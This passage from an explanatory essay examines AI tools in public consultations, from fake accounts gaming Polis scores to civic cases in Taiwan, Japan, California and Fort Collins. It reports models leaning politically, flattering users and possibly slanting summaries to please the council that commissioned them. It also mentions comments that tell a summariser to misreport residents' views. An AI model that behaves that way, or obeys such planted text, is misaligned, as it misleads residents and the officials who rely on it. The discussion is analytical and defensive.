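Cross-group scores are vulnerable to manipulation through the smallest group. They offer some protection that simple counts don't, because flooding one group doesn't help a statement that another group rejects.

In the earlier example of 100 residents in groups of 80 and 20, the developer's route has 56 supporters in the large group and 4 in the small one. The small group's factor in the Polis score is (1 + 4)/(2 + 20), or about 0.23. If 60 fake members join that group and all support the route, the factor becomes (1 + 64)/(2 + 80), or about 0.79.

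| | Overall support | Small group's factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake members | 60% | 0.23 | about 0.16 |
| 60 fake members in the large group | 75% | 0.23 | about 0.19 |
| 60 fake members in the small group | 75% | 0.79 | about 0.55 |

The developer's route now beats the earlier bus, which scored 0.47. If the fake members also vote against the earlier bus, its score falls to about 0.13.

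The developer needs only 12 fake members, not 60. To raise a group's factor to one half, an attacker needs *n* − 2*s* fake members, where *n* is the group's real size and *s* the number of real supporters. Adding 12 here would barely change overall support (from 60 to 64 per cent). In a group of 1,000 with 200 supporters, the attacker would need 600, which is still few for someone who can run thousands of AI personas.

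To be placed in the right group, the fake members must vote like its real members on other subjects. Polis makes this easier by showing participants what each group believes. Alternatively, 60 accounts that vote alike on everything might form a group of their own. If they all opposed a statement, their group's factor in its score would be 1/62, or about 0.02, so almost no statement they opposed could score well.

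This is a calculation, not a recorded attack, and it assumes the software keeps the original groups when the fake members join. But an organiser who uses cross-group scores on an open website should worry about small numbers of fake accounts that would have little effect on an ordinary poll.

### Keeping fake participants out

| Defence | Main cost | Where people have tried or proposed it |
|---|---|---|
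| Random invitations | Most residents can't take part | Taiwan's 2024 assembly and "We the People" |
| Looking for suspicious behaviour | Misses careful attackers and may exclude real people | The UK vaping consultation |
| Asking senders to confirm | Few people reply | The California air regulator |
| Letting people search for their own name | Exposes who commented | The California case |
| Proof of personhood | Privacy, and people without documents | Proposed by Schroeder and colleagues |
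| A small fee | Puts off poorer residents | Proposed by Schroeder and colleagues |

Random invitations are the strongest of these defences because fake people can't invite themselves. If a town of 100,000 draws 400 names and a developer has put 60 false ones on the register, an average of 0.24 false names will be drawn. The drawback, as in Fishkin's trilemma, is that most people can't take part. A parent who knows about a problem with a school route will probably not be among the 400, so the council still needs an open channel. It could use that channel to find out what people are worried about, then use the random sample to find out how many agree.

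Invitations to deliberate also need protection from forgery. In the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, recorded in early 2024, Tang says that all government text messages, including these invitations, now come from the number 111, which outsiders can't forge. The number shows residents that the government sent the message, but it doesn't show the government whether a person answered. Tang also says that the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots no longer work well enough, and recommends judging messages by who sends them and how the senders behave instead of by whether the content looks real.

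Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a human, and preferably to one who has no other account. The second condition matters because one person with 60 accounts would do as much damage as 60 bots. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger credentials among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive, but "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks such as eye scans create a privacy risk, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. In the town, a bus driver who wants to criticise the bus company would face a similar risk on a smaller scale.

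The paper suggests letting people post anonymously after verification, and verifying them again from time to time. In the best version, one organisation confirms that a participant is a resident, and the platform receives only confirmation that the voter is a resident who hasn't yet voted. People still have to trust that the organisation and the platform don't combine their records. Verification also can't show whether a resident is voting sincerely or has sold the account.

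A fee deters mass submissions more than it deters small, targeted manipulation. At £1 each, the 90,835 vaping responses would have cost about £91,000, which might have prevented them, but the 12 accounts that could capture a small Polis group would cost only £12.

The defences against comments filed under other people's names are weaker because they depend on the victims. In the California case, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* lets people search the names on the comments, but they have to suspect a problem first. Writing to a random sample of the named senders is better, provided the agency treats a missing reply as a warning and follows up by phone. After the board had voted, the California regulator concluded that five replies were too few to settle anything.

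### Bias, sycophancy and persuasion

Even if every comment is genuine, the AI that handles them may skew the result. A model with training bias favours one side whoever is using it, because of the text it learned from or how its developer tuned it. It might write up the whole town's comments in favour of the eastern route. A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear, so it would tell the nurse that the eastern route is sensible and the warehouse manager that the western one is. A persuasive model changes what users want, and would leave the nurse wanting the western route.

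**Training bias.** In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by a Cornell professor, asked two models whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model chose Democrats 97 per cent of the time and Grok chose Republicans 92 per cent of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, gives the counts. Each model answered three times for each of 479 races, giving 1,437 answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose a major-party candidate 1,111 times, of which 1,082 were Democrats. Grok 4.7 did so 1,038 times, of which 952 were Republicans. Most of the other answers were refusals.

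Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026) found that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models weren't just picking the local favourite.

The models had to name one candidate without hedging, so any slight preference became a definite answer. The public chat apps refused to answer the question. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. That is a fair defence of ChatGPT, but a council that commissions a consultation tool would probably get one built on the developer interface. The test shows that two leading models can lean in opposite directions, so the choice of supplier isn't neutral, but it doesn't measure how much either model would slant a summary of bus comments.

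The lean may come partly from web searches, which both models could run, and not only from training. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of answers, and posts or pages from X, which shares an owner with Grok, in 41 per cent. When the researchers turned search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Since they changed both the question and the search setting, it is unclear which change led to the refusals. A cautious organiser would still stop a summariser from searching the web, because the summariser needs only the residents' comments.

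**Sycophancy.** The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on who is asking. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users in five states asked the same election questions from their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale and were not shown the memory setting.

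With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or a bit less than a tenth of a point. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. The results are preliminary and the effect is small. A chatbot that remembers someone's interest in farming might also just talk more about farms, so the slant isn't necessarily flattery.

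If ten people at a table each have a private assistant with a memory, each gets a slightly different account of a bus plan, and a moderator would not notice this by reading one answer. Weinberg warns more generally in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), a Carnegie article, that personalised background material can leave people in the same discussion with different facts. Switching memory off and giving everyone the same briefing is a simple solution, though people who need a plainer version then lose some help. Stronger flattery does more damage, since Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that it amplifies extreme views.

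A model may slant a summary to suit whoever commissioned it. For example, a model exposed to the council's press releases may infer that the council favours the eastern route and put the supportive comments first. The residents would never see this happen. The council can reduce the risk by not telling the model its preference, and by running the summary again with instructions that suggest the opposite preference. If the two versions differ in more than wording, neither is safe to use.

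Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory work in which language models were used to persuade people and shifted their deep-seated beliefs. The charity experiment described earlier is more relevant to AI moderation, because the AI was only meant to help groups talk and still changed where the money went. The Habermas Machine's tests were too small to rule out a modest effect of the same kind.

Even a modest shift in opinion matters when one model moderates every conversation. In a vote of 10,000 people, the standard error is about half a percentage point. A two-point shift caused by the moderator would therefore look like a real difference in public opinion, and it could turn a 51–49 majority into a 49–51 minority. As in the charity experiment, only a comparison with groups that had no AI, or a different one, would reveal the shift.

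### Testing for a lean

A mirror test checks a summary for bias. The organiser copies the comments, swaps "east" and "west" throughout (along with landmarks such as the hospital and the industrial estate), and runs the software again. If the first summary calls the eastern supporters "concerned residents" and the second calls the western supporters "a vocal group", the model is treating the same arguments differently. The test takes an afternoon and can be done even if the supplier won't explain how its model works.

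Running several models in parallel is another option. Convovo's two models agreed in less than a tenth of the races, so a council that compared them would have noticed the disagreement at once. Agreement is less informative, because models can share a fault, such as the tendency to lose unusual opinions. Canada's officials used several models to summarise their AI strategy consultation, but the summaries still covered some sceptical groups badly. The extra computing costs little, but a person has to resolve the differences, and averaging a left-leaning summary with a right-leaning one doesn't produce a neutral one.

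Publishing the prompts and code lets outsiders repeat the analysis. Polis, Talk to the City and Sensemaker all have public code. Publication reveals some kinds of bias, such as an instruction to "focus on economic benefits", but not bias inside the model, which no one can detect by reading the code. It also helps attackers, because someone who knows the prompt can write a comment that instructs the software to report that most residents want the developer's route. Organisers should screen for such comments before they publish anything.

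### Who controls the system

A council that uses AI for deliberation may depend on a supplier. Weinberg argues that a few private companies control most of the systems that AI-assisted deliberation relies on, and that they can discontinue these systems, change their terms or alter how they work without asking anyone.

Suppose a council uses AI to summarise residents' comments in spring and again in autumn, and the autumn summary shows half as much concern about fares. Residents may have got used to the new fares, or the supplier may have replaced the model in July with one that files fares under "cost of living". The council can tell only if it kept the spring comments and can run them through the new model. It may be unable to do this if the supplier holds the data and charges for every run.

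According to Weinberg, the problems begin before the contract is signed, when a public body without technical staff writes a vague specification. The supplier interprets it loosely, and the contract ends up containing promises that nobody can enforce. Officials then waive the right to audit the algorithms or rarely use it. Weinberg says this happens routinely but gives no figures or named contracts, so it is hard to know how common it is. The description does seem to fit how a small council would buy software for its first AI consultation.

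Councils also have no recognised certificate to ask for. Election technology has international monitoring norms, whereas Weinberg describes AI for deliberation as operating in "a near-total standards vacuum". The article suggests that bodies such as the OECD, which already evaluates deliberative processes, should set minimum requirements for transparency, auditing, minority views and control of data. Until they do, each council has to write its own requirements.

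The contract should require the supplier to name the exact model version and give notice before changing it. The council should hold the comments in a format another company can use, and the supplier shouldn't reuse them commercially. Weinberg would make renewal depend on a real audit. The obstacle is staffing, because the council can't use a right to audit unless someone there can carry one out, and people with those skills usually earn more elsewhere.

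Public bodies can also build or run the software themselves. The British government built Consult in-house. One of the interviewing experiments described earlier ran a small open model on local computers, where no supplier can change it from outside. Open models need maintenance, though, and may be less capable. Weinberg wants governments and foundations to pay for shared open-source platforms, which would spare each town the cost.

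Participants can check some of the software's work if they can see how it classed their words. On Polis they can watch the opinion groups form, and Talk to the City links each claim to a quotation. Weinberg also wants people to be told how the system categorised and weighted what they said, and to be able to object to mistakes. Tools for checking results after a consultation remain underdeveloped, and most people may not use them, just as few Habermolt users corrected their agents. The objection process also needs the same protection as the consultation, because a swarm could file a thousand false objections to an accurate summary.

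Public ownership removes the supplier's conflict of interest but not the government's, since the council may have the most to gain from a favourable summary. The American comment website belongs to the government, and Marcum and Haddad had to compare archived copies of its code to discover that officials had removed the faulty question on 4 September 2026. Anyone could have done this, because a website sends its code to every visitor. A model on a private server leaves no such record. If the council or its supplier changes the model's instructions the night before the report comes out, residents will know only if someone independent keeps a copy of both versions.

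## How institutions answer what they hear

Better software can't make a council act on what residents say, even if the council keeps out fake residents, tests its software for bias and publishes an accurate summary.

Several people who build or study these systems have come to think that the institution's reply matters most. Tang says broad listening needs only a "committed listening partner" who agrees to respond point by point to what a language model has summarised. In Bowling Green, Tang says, local developers and museum curators were among those who promised to do this. Noveck argues from Brazil's experience that participation is meaningful only when it feeds into decisions, and complains that evaluators count participants instead of looking for effects on policy. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that Takahiro Anno, a Japanese software engineer who is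 now a legislator, also thinks people will tire of contributing unless they can see politicians act on what they hear.

In 2023, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed people about their trust in government. Fewer than one in three thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation, a smaller share than in 2021, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*.

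### What to settle before anyone speaks

At a workshop in Tokyo in 2026, Tang said organisers owe people an "engagement contract", so that they know beforehand how their words will affect a decision. For the bus consultation, the council would have to settle six questions:

1. Who sets the question? If the council asks "east or west?", the nurse who wants an earlier bus has lost before she starts.
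2. Who takes part? An open website and a lottery produce very different groups.
3. Who must reply, and by when? "The council will consider all responses" names nobody and sets no date.
4. What binds the council? It might promise to read the results, to answer them or to carry them out.
5. What happens if it refuses? Residents may have no further step, or they may be able to force a vote.
6. Who pays once the founders have left? Someone has to run the website after the enthusiastic councillor loses her seat.

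Tang adds that the contract should list what the government will not do. For example, a government should promise in advance not to censor everything online, even if a popular vote demands it. The town might promise to keep the only bus that wheelchair users can board, however people vote. Such a promise protects minorities better than a cross-group score does, because it doesn't depend on how software sorts people into groups.

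### vTaiwan and Uber

Volunteers from Taiwan's civic technology community g0v started vTaiwan after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when students occupied the legislature over a trade agreement with China. In vTaiwan, a ministry brings a question, people discuss it online, and officials then go through the results in public with the companies and groups concerned.

Uber is the best-known case. The company was letting drivers without professional licences carry passengers, and taxi drivers were furious. In 2015 vTaiwan opened a Polis conversation about it. Supporters and opponents of Uber formed separate groups, but both wanted insurance for passengers and proper licences for drivers. Officials took these points into a public meeting with Uber and the taxi trade. The following year the transport ministry created a class of taxi that people could book through an app and that didn't have to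 be painted yellow.

Uber suspended its service in early 2017, after the legislature raised the fines for unlicensed operators, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental firms. The conversation seems to have helped the government work out what to ask for, but it took fines to get the company to comply.

The urgency of the issue and the government's lack of a settled position probably also helped. An official who has already decided has little use for a consultation, but one whose colleagues disagree can use the result as political cover. Uber is therefore a favourable case, and weak evidence of what happens when a ministry has already decided. Ministries also had no obligation to bring questions to vTaiwan.

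### Join and the duty to reply

On Join, which Tang helped build inside the government, anyone can start a petition. Once it has enough signatures, typically 5,000, the responsible ministry has to respond, though it may refuse the request. Administrative rules also require each ministry to have participation officers, civil servants whose job includes involving the public in the ministry's work. Tang recalls about 100 "collaborative debates" between government and the public during this period.

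The threshold limits how many replies ministries must write, and it favours concerns that are spread across the country. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so 5,000 signatures is roughly one person in 4,700. The 200 residents worried about the school route would get no answer under that threshold, even if every one of them signed. In a town of 100,000, the same proportion would be 21 signatures, which they could collect in an afternoon, so a threshold has to fit the population that a decision affects. A developer could also reach 21 signatures with fake accounts, so each signature has to come from a real person.

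According to Schneier and Sanders, Anno toured Taiwan with his team and found that the use of Join had contracted. He said the platform had lost its engineering support, as well as its "star" steward when Tang left the government. He gives no figures, and he was there to plan a rival system, so his account is more an impression than a measurement. It is still plausible, because a rule can require a ministry to reply after its champion has gone but can't ensure that the reply is good, and people stop writing petitions if the answers become routine. Anno concluded that his own tools must keep working without a charismatic leader or paid human facilitators.

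### Team Mirai

Anno's alternative is for a political party to do the listening. In 2024 he ran for governor of Tokyo and came fifth of 56 candidates. He posted his manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to one another's code, and invited the public to edit it. One user suggested public funding for a vaccine that pregnant women take to protect their babies against RSV, a respiratory virus. Anno accepted the change within a day. The funding later became national policy, although there is no sign that the manifesto was the reason.

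He accepted 87 changes in that campaign, some of them technical. In 2025 he founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in the upper house. By then a chatbot could turn an ordinary conversation into a proposed edit, so people no longer needed to know how GitHub worked. The new manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, 190 of which came through the chatbot.

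| Route | Suggestions | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the chatbot | about 9,500 | 190 | 2% |
| Directly | about 200 | 158 | about 80% |
| Total | about 9,700 | 348 | 3.6% |

The second row is approximate because the 98 per cent is a rounded figure. The chatbot multiplied the number of suggestions by about fifty but only roughly doubled the number accepted. Some of the direct edits may have been corrections by people close to the party, which would be easy to accept, and many chatbot suggestions may have been duplicates. Still, someone who looked only at the 9,700 would greatly overestimate the public's influence.

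Anno decides which suggestions to accept. He says he uses them to find views he would otherwise miss. He doesn't treat them as votes, because he knows his users are not a representative sample. This is a sensible use of a self-selected group, and it also means the party has no duty to follow any suggestion, however many people make it. People whose suggestions are rejected can see what the party chose instead and vote for someone else.

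In February 2026, Team Mirai won nearly four million votes and its first 11 seats in the lower house, according to *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*. For that election it collected more than 6,000 policy suggestions and 38,000 questions. While the major parties were promising to cut the sales tax, Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the subject and proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead of a cut. The party was willing to take a position that looked unpopular after listening to the public, but it is hard to tell whether the suggestions led to that position or Anno would have chosen it anyway.

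With 11 of the chamber's 465 members, the party can't pass much. Its main achievement beyond its own members is an agreement that the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which dominates Japanese politics, will start using two of the smaller party's tools. One explains bills to the public and answers questions about them, and the other publishes a party's finances. Both could make politics easier to follow, but the agreement doesn't include the tool that interviews voters, and neither tool requires the LDP to answer anyone.

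The party has found a source of money in Japan's public subsidies for political parties. Team Mirai's share rose from roughly $1 million after it won its first seat to about $5 million after the 2026 election, and it will continue only as long as the party keeps winning votes. The party spends some of this money on engineers, and its software is free for other parties to use. Anno's other condition, independence from a charismatic leader, looks much further from being met, since he founded the party, chooses its policies and was still the lead engineer on some of its software after his election.

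### Engaged California

The state government runs California's version, Engaged California. Governor Gavin Newsom's administration launched it after the Palisades fire in early 2025 to ask residents how they wanted to rebuild. According to Lukensmeyer, tens of thousands of people posted ideas, responded to other people's and voted on priorities. Staff then identified themes and disagreements and invited participants to discuss the most complex questions in more depth, with recommendations to follow.

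The site provided its information in eight language versions, including Armenian, Tagalog and two written forms of Chinese. People could post in their own language, but nobody translated the posts. A Korean speaker who had lost a house could tell the state what she needed, but couldn't read what her Spanish-speaking neighbours had written. The site therefore let the state listen to residents but allowed little deliberation between them. This was avoidable, since the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe had used machine translation in 24 official languages several years earlier, as the OECD describes.

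Lukensmeyer names no decision about the recovery that changed because of what people wrote. The programme sits in California's Office of Data and Innovation, and its director reports directly to the governor. Other officials can't easily ignore the results while the governor is interested, but this arrangement becomes a weakness if the next governor isn't. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and Lukensmeyer asks whether the programme will survive a change of administration.

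### Fort Collins votes on an assembly's plan

Fort Collins, Colorado, went further than any of these and let the whole city decide. It did so without AI, which makes it a useful comparison because its successes and failures came from the institutions.

The City of Fort Collins owned about 165 acres where a university stadium had stood. In 2021 voters restricted the land to uses such as parks, natural areas and wildlife rescue, but residents still disagreed about which of these uses to choose. In August 2024 the council voted 3–2 to put the question to a civic assembly, according to the city's announcement, *Council Approves New Engagement Tactic for Hughes* (2024). The council promised to "review and publicly respond" to the assembly's proposals, according to the city's *Engaging the Community on the Future of Hughes*.

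A lottery selected twenty residents, balanced by age, district, housing, income and education. They spent thirty hours on the question over two weekends in April and May 2025. A recommendation needed support from at least 75 per cent of the 19 who voted on the last day. The City of Fort Collins' *Hughes Civic Assembly* (2025), the assembly's final report, lists the results. The last column below comes from the City of Fort Collins' *Ballot Question 2H* (2025), the version the council wrote and put to voters.

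| Proposal | Delegates in favour | The council's version |
|---|---|---|
| Many uses, including a bike park and natural area | 17 of 19 | Yes |
| Natural area on part of the site | 17 of 19 | Up to 60 acres |
| Centre for gatherings, education and wildlife rehabilitation | 15 of 19 | Up to 30 acres for education and wildlife |
| Bike park on part of the site, as a major use | 9 of 19 | Up to 35 acres |
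| Natural area on the whole site | 3 of 19 | No |

The bike park was contentious, and the council received six protests about the wording of the ballot question. One resident argued that voters would think the council was simply accepting the assembly's recommendations, when the assembly had not recommended a bike park. City staff replied that the assembly clearly had. The council rejected all six protests by 6–1 (City of Fort Collins, *City Council Proceedings*, 2025). The dissenting member felt that the council had diminished the assembly's work by not honouring the 75 per cent rule.

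Both sides had a case. Seventeen delegates supported a combination of uses that included a bike park, but only nine supported the bike park on its own. Nine more were neutral and only one was opposed. The acreages came from the council. *The People's Plan for Hughes* (2025), a sympathetic account from the think tank New America, attributes the 60 acres of natural area to the assembly, but the assembly's report gives no such figure. Whoever turned "a portion of the site" into a number had a lot of influence over what the plan meant, and a language model that writes a group statement has the same kind of influence. The council could have asked the twenty delegates to approve its final wording before the election, which would have taken an evening.

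Meanwhile, residents who wanted the whole site to be a natural area had collected enough signatures for their own measure, so both plans appeared on the same ballot. Larimer County's *Election Summary Report* (2025) gives the unofficial count as of nine days after the vote.

| Measure | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's multi-use plan | 37,218 | 17,733 | 67.7% |
| Natural area on the whole site | 25,148 | 29,331 | 46.2% |

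About 55,000 people voted on each measure, so several thousand must have said yes to both. Lukensmeyer calls the result the first time in US history that a public vote had ratified a citizens' assembly's recommendations, and takes it to mean that voters trusted the deliberative process. The evidence doesn't establish that trust, because someone who wanted a bike park or a raptor hospital had a reason to vote for the plan without caring who had thought of it. CBS News began its report by saying that voters had approved a bike park, which fewer than half of the delegates had supported on its own. A researcher could have tested whether the assembly itself won votes by describing the plan to two random groups of voters and mentioning the assembly to only one.

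The vote settled the argument over what kind of place the site should be, but it didn't provide any money. The measure requires the city to proceed "as planning, design and funding allow". According to the City of Fort Collins' *Agenda Item Summary* (2025) for councillors, staff would identify the funding over time. Planning began in April 2026. By November the city had surveyed the site and was working with Indigenous representatives, whose involvement the assembly had strongly supported. It expects to finish a conceptual plan in 2027, according to the City of Fort Collins' *Foothills Multi-Use Site*.

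### The cases side by side

| | Join | Team Mirai | Engaged California | Fort Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the question? | Petitioners | The party, though anyone can propose an edit | The state | The council, within limits that voters had set |
| Who takes part? | Anyone who signs | Anyone online | Residents, mostly online | Twenty people chosen by lottery, then all voters |
| Who must reply? | The ministry, once enough people sign | Nobody | Lukensmeyer describes no fixed duty | The council |
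| What binds? | The duty to answer | Nothing | Nothing | The result of the public vote |
| What can people do after a refusal? | Campaign or petition again | Vote for another party | Vote for another governor | Collect signatures for a rival measure |
| Who pays? | The government | Public subsidies that depend on votes | The state, under one governor so far | The city, which still has to find money to build |

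The differences in the last three rows have little to do with technology. The California and Team Mirai systems use far more software than Fort Collins did, yet Fort Collins gave its residents the most control over the outcome. It could give them that control partly because it asked about one piece of land that it already owned. A national party writing a manifesto can't hold a public vote on each of 348 edits.

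### Fifty uses of AI in 22 countries

Four or five famous cases can mislead, because people write about the ones that seem to work. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), partly funded by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, collected 50 uses of AI in public participation from 22 countries and grouped them by what the software did. The most common uses were sorting comments, answering questions through a chatbot and translating. Most of the 50 were local, and 32 were pilots or one-off projects.

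The cases came from desk research, and the OECD warns that the findings don't generalise to all uses of AI in participation. The study catalogues tools but doesn't test whether they changed decisions. For individual cases, it mostly reports effort and turnout. In Cambridge, England, council staff estimated that software halved the time they needed to analyse comments on a design code for new buildings. In Austria, about 6,000 people used Polis to comment on the draft recommendations of a national climate assembly. In Finland, more than 18,000 took part in a national Polis conversation. These figures are useful to an organiser with a small budget, but they are also the kind of measure Noveck complains about.

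The study says the effect of public participation on policy is often limited or hard to assess, and attributes this to a lack of political will, one-off processes, and consultations that officials hold only because the law requires them. It also reports agreement in the research literature that AI can't fix this disconnect between participation and policy. That seems right about political will, though it may be slightly too pessimistic about officials who would like to answer people but can't process what they receive.

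Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) puts the point more hopefully in its summary, arguing that AI can strengthen participation only if it expands governments' capacity to listen. But a government can have that capacity and not use it. The US officials who received thousands of complaints about copyright, for example, had a way to count them.

Better evidence would be easy to collect. Before a consultation opens, officials could write down what they would decide without it and give the note to an auditor, who would later compare it with the actual decision. If the two matched for twenty consultations in a row, either the officials were unusually good at guessing what the public wanted or the consultations made no difference. An official could cheat by writing down a decision nobody intended to make, so the auditor should also see the drafts and budgets from that time.

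The study also found that 69 per cent of people who feel they have a say in government decisions report high trust in their government, compared with 22 per cent of those who feel they don't. The OECD treats this as a reason to give people more of a say. The effect could partly run the other way, since people who already trust their government are more likely to believe it listens. If feeling heard does produce trust, governments may also be tempted to create that feeling without giving people any real influence.

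### Deferring to people and to machines

The council could commit to carrying out whatever its assembly or its software reports, but whether it should is a different problem.

Cristina Lafont's objection to blind deference is strongest here, because a binding promise would make everyone else live with whatever forty residents chose. She would still use such assemblies to challenge decisions, put neglected subjects on the agenda and inform public debate, but would leave decisions to institutions that all citizens can hold to account.

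The political theorist Hélène Landemore is much more willing to give power to people chosen by lottery. She argues that they can be democratic representatives because everyone has an equal chance of serving, whereas elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. On this view, Lafont's complaint is too broad, because it would also count obeying ordinary laws as blind deference. Residents already live under laws that legislators made without them, often for reasons they never heard. Landemore also wants assemblies to be open to ideas from the wider public and to work alongside referendums. The OECD cites her for the hope that AI could ease the trade-off between deliberation and mass participation.

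Defenders of Lafont have a good reply, that voters can remove legislators. The twenty Fort Collins delegates went home in May, and voters could not have removed them in November. But the city's voters could reject the plan, which answers this objection nearly as well because no one had to defer to the delegates.

The public vote brings back Fishkin's trilemma, though, because most of the 55,000 voters had not spent thirty hours on the question. Lafont cares whether the assembly's reasons reached them, and the ballot question did little to convey them. For example, 17 delegates agreed that the land would not heal if the city left it alone, because several experts had told them so. That was a direct reply to people who wanted to leave the whole site to nature, and perhaps the most useful thing the assembly learned. The council left it out of the ballot question and listed the new amenities.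 A short statement of the delegates' main reasons, including those of the three who preferred a natural area, could have gone to every voter with the ballot.

In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They say that people who disagree deeply need a procedure that is fair and that everyone can see is fair, and that a model's output doesn't meet this standard. They are more comfortable with AI in informal public life, where it can help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

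It isn't obvious which side of this line a consultation falls on. A summary that officials may ignore is informal. Once the council promises to answer every point in it, as Tang recommends, the model helps set the council's agenda, because a concern it omits will get no answer. Join avoids this by basing the duty to reply on a count of signatures, which anyone can understand and check. The council could use both methods, answering everything in the AI's summary and any concern that a set number of residents had signed. Its formal duty would then not depend on the model alone, and residents could still get an answer about the school route if the model missed it.

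Supporters of AI can fairly reply that without it, a tired official usually chooses which of 10,000 comments to mention, and the procedure is rarely transparent. That is a good reason to use a model as well as the official, but it doesn't answer Lazar and Manuali's point about decisions, because a fault in an informal habit doesn't justify building the same fault into a formal rule.

### Advice, answers and binding results

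An institution must also decide how firmly to commit to acting on what it hears. Under an advisory design, it receives the results and may do as it likes with them. In 2010, more than 3,400 people in nineteen US cities spent a day discussing the national debt and agreed on a mix of higher revenue and lower spending. Lukensmeyer recounts that Congress failed to agree on anything meaningful at the time. No one had promised the participants anything, so Congress did not have to explain to them why it hadn't acted on their recommendations.

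Advisory consultations are still useful for early questions, such as what people find hardest about travelling at night, when there is no proposal yet to accept or refuse. They also suit Team Mirai, whose supporters can see that Anno makes the choices. They do harm when the organiser lets participants believe the decision is theirs.

A reply-or-explain design requires the institution to accept each proposal or publish its reasons for refusing. Lukensmeyer proposes a strong version for the US Congress. If Congress had formally requested an assembly, the recommendations would bypass committees and go to the floor of both houses, where members could still vote no but would have to defend their positions in public. Ireland has used a related process for its national assemblies, whose recommendations went to parliamentary committees and led to referendums on same-sex marriage in 2015 and abortion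 in 2018.

AI helps most with this design, because it reduces the time needed to reply to comments as well as to read them. A council that spent five minutes writing to each of 10,000 people would need 833 hours. If software sorts the comments into forty themes and an official spends two hours answering each theme, the council needs 80. It can then use the links between themes and comments to send each answer to the people who raised that theme, such as the 200 who mentioned the school route. If someone receives an answer about an issue they didn't raise, that reveals an error in the sorting.

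A council could abuse the system by letting a model write the answers too. It could then publish forty polite explanations of why it won't change anything, without any councillor having read the comments or the replies. A named councillor should therefore sign each answer and be available to defend it at a public meeting. Residents also need a way to challenge refusals, or refusals will become routine. The town could let a few hundred residents who dispute a refusal force a full council vote on it.

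Binding designs give people the most power, but they also make mistakes hardest to correct. If an advisory report overlooks night workers, the council can apologise and issue a new timetable, but a binding report may already have committed it to a ten-year contract. Binding results also make manipulation more profitable. A developer who can improve a Polis score with twelve fake accounts gains little if the council can reject the result, and a great deal if it can't. For both reasons, an AI summary of an open consultation is a poor basis for a binding decision.

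A public vote is a much better one. Election officials check who is voting, everyone can read the question, and the count needs no interpretation. It is also slow and expensive, so a town could hold one on the use of a large site but not on every bus stop. For the bus stops, the duty to reply will usually be enough, provided the council budgets staff time for replies when it funds the consultation. A rule against opening a new consultation until the council has answered the last one would make that duty hard to forget.
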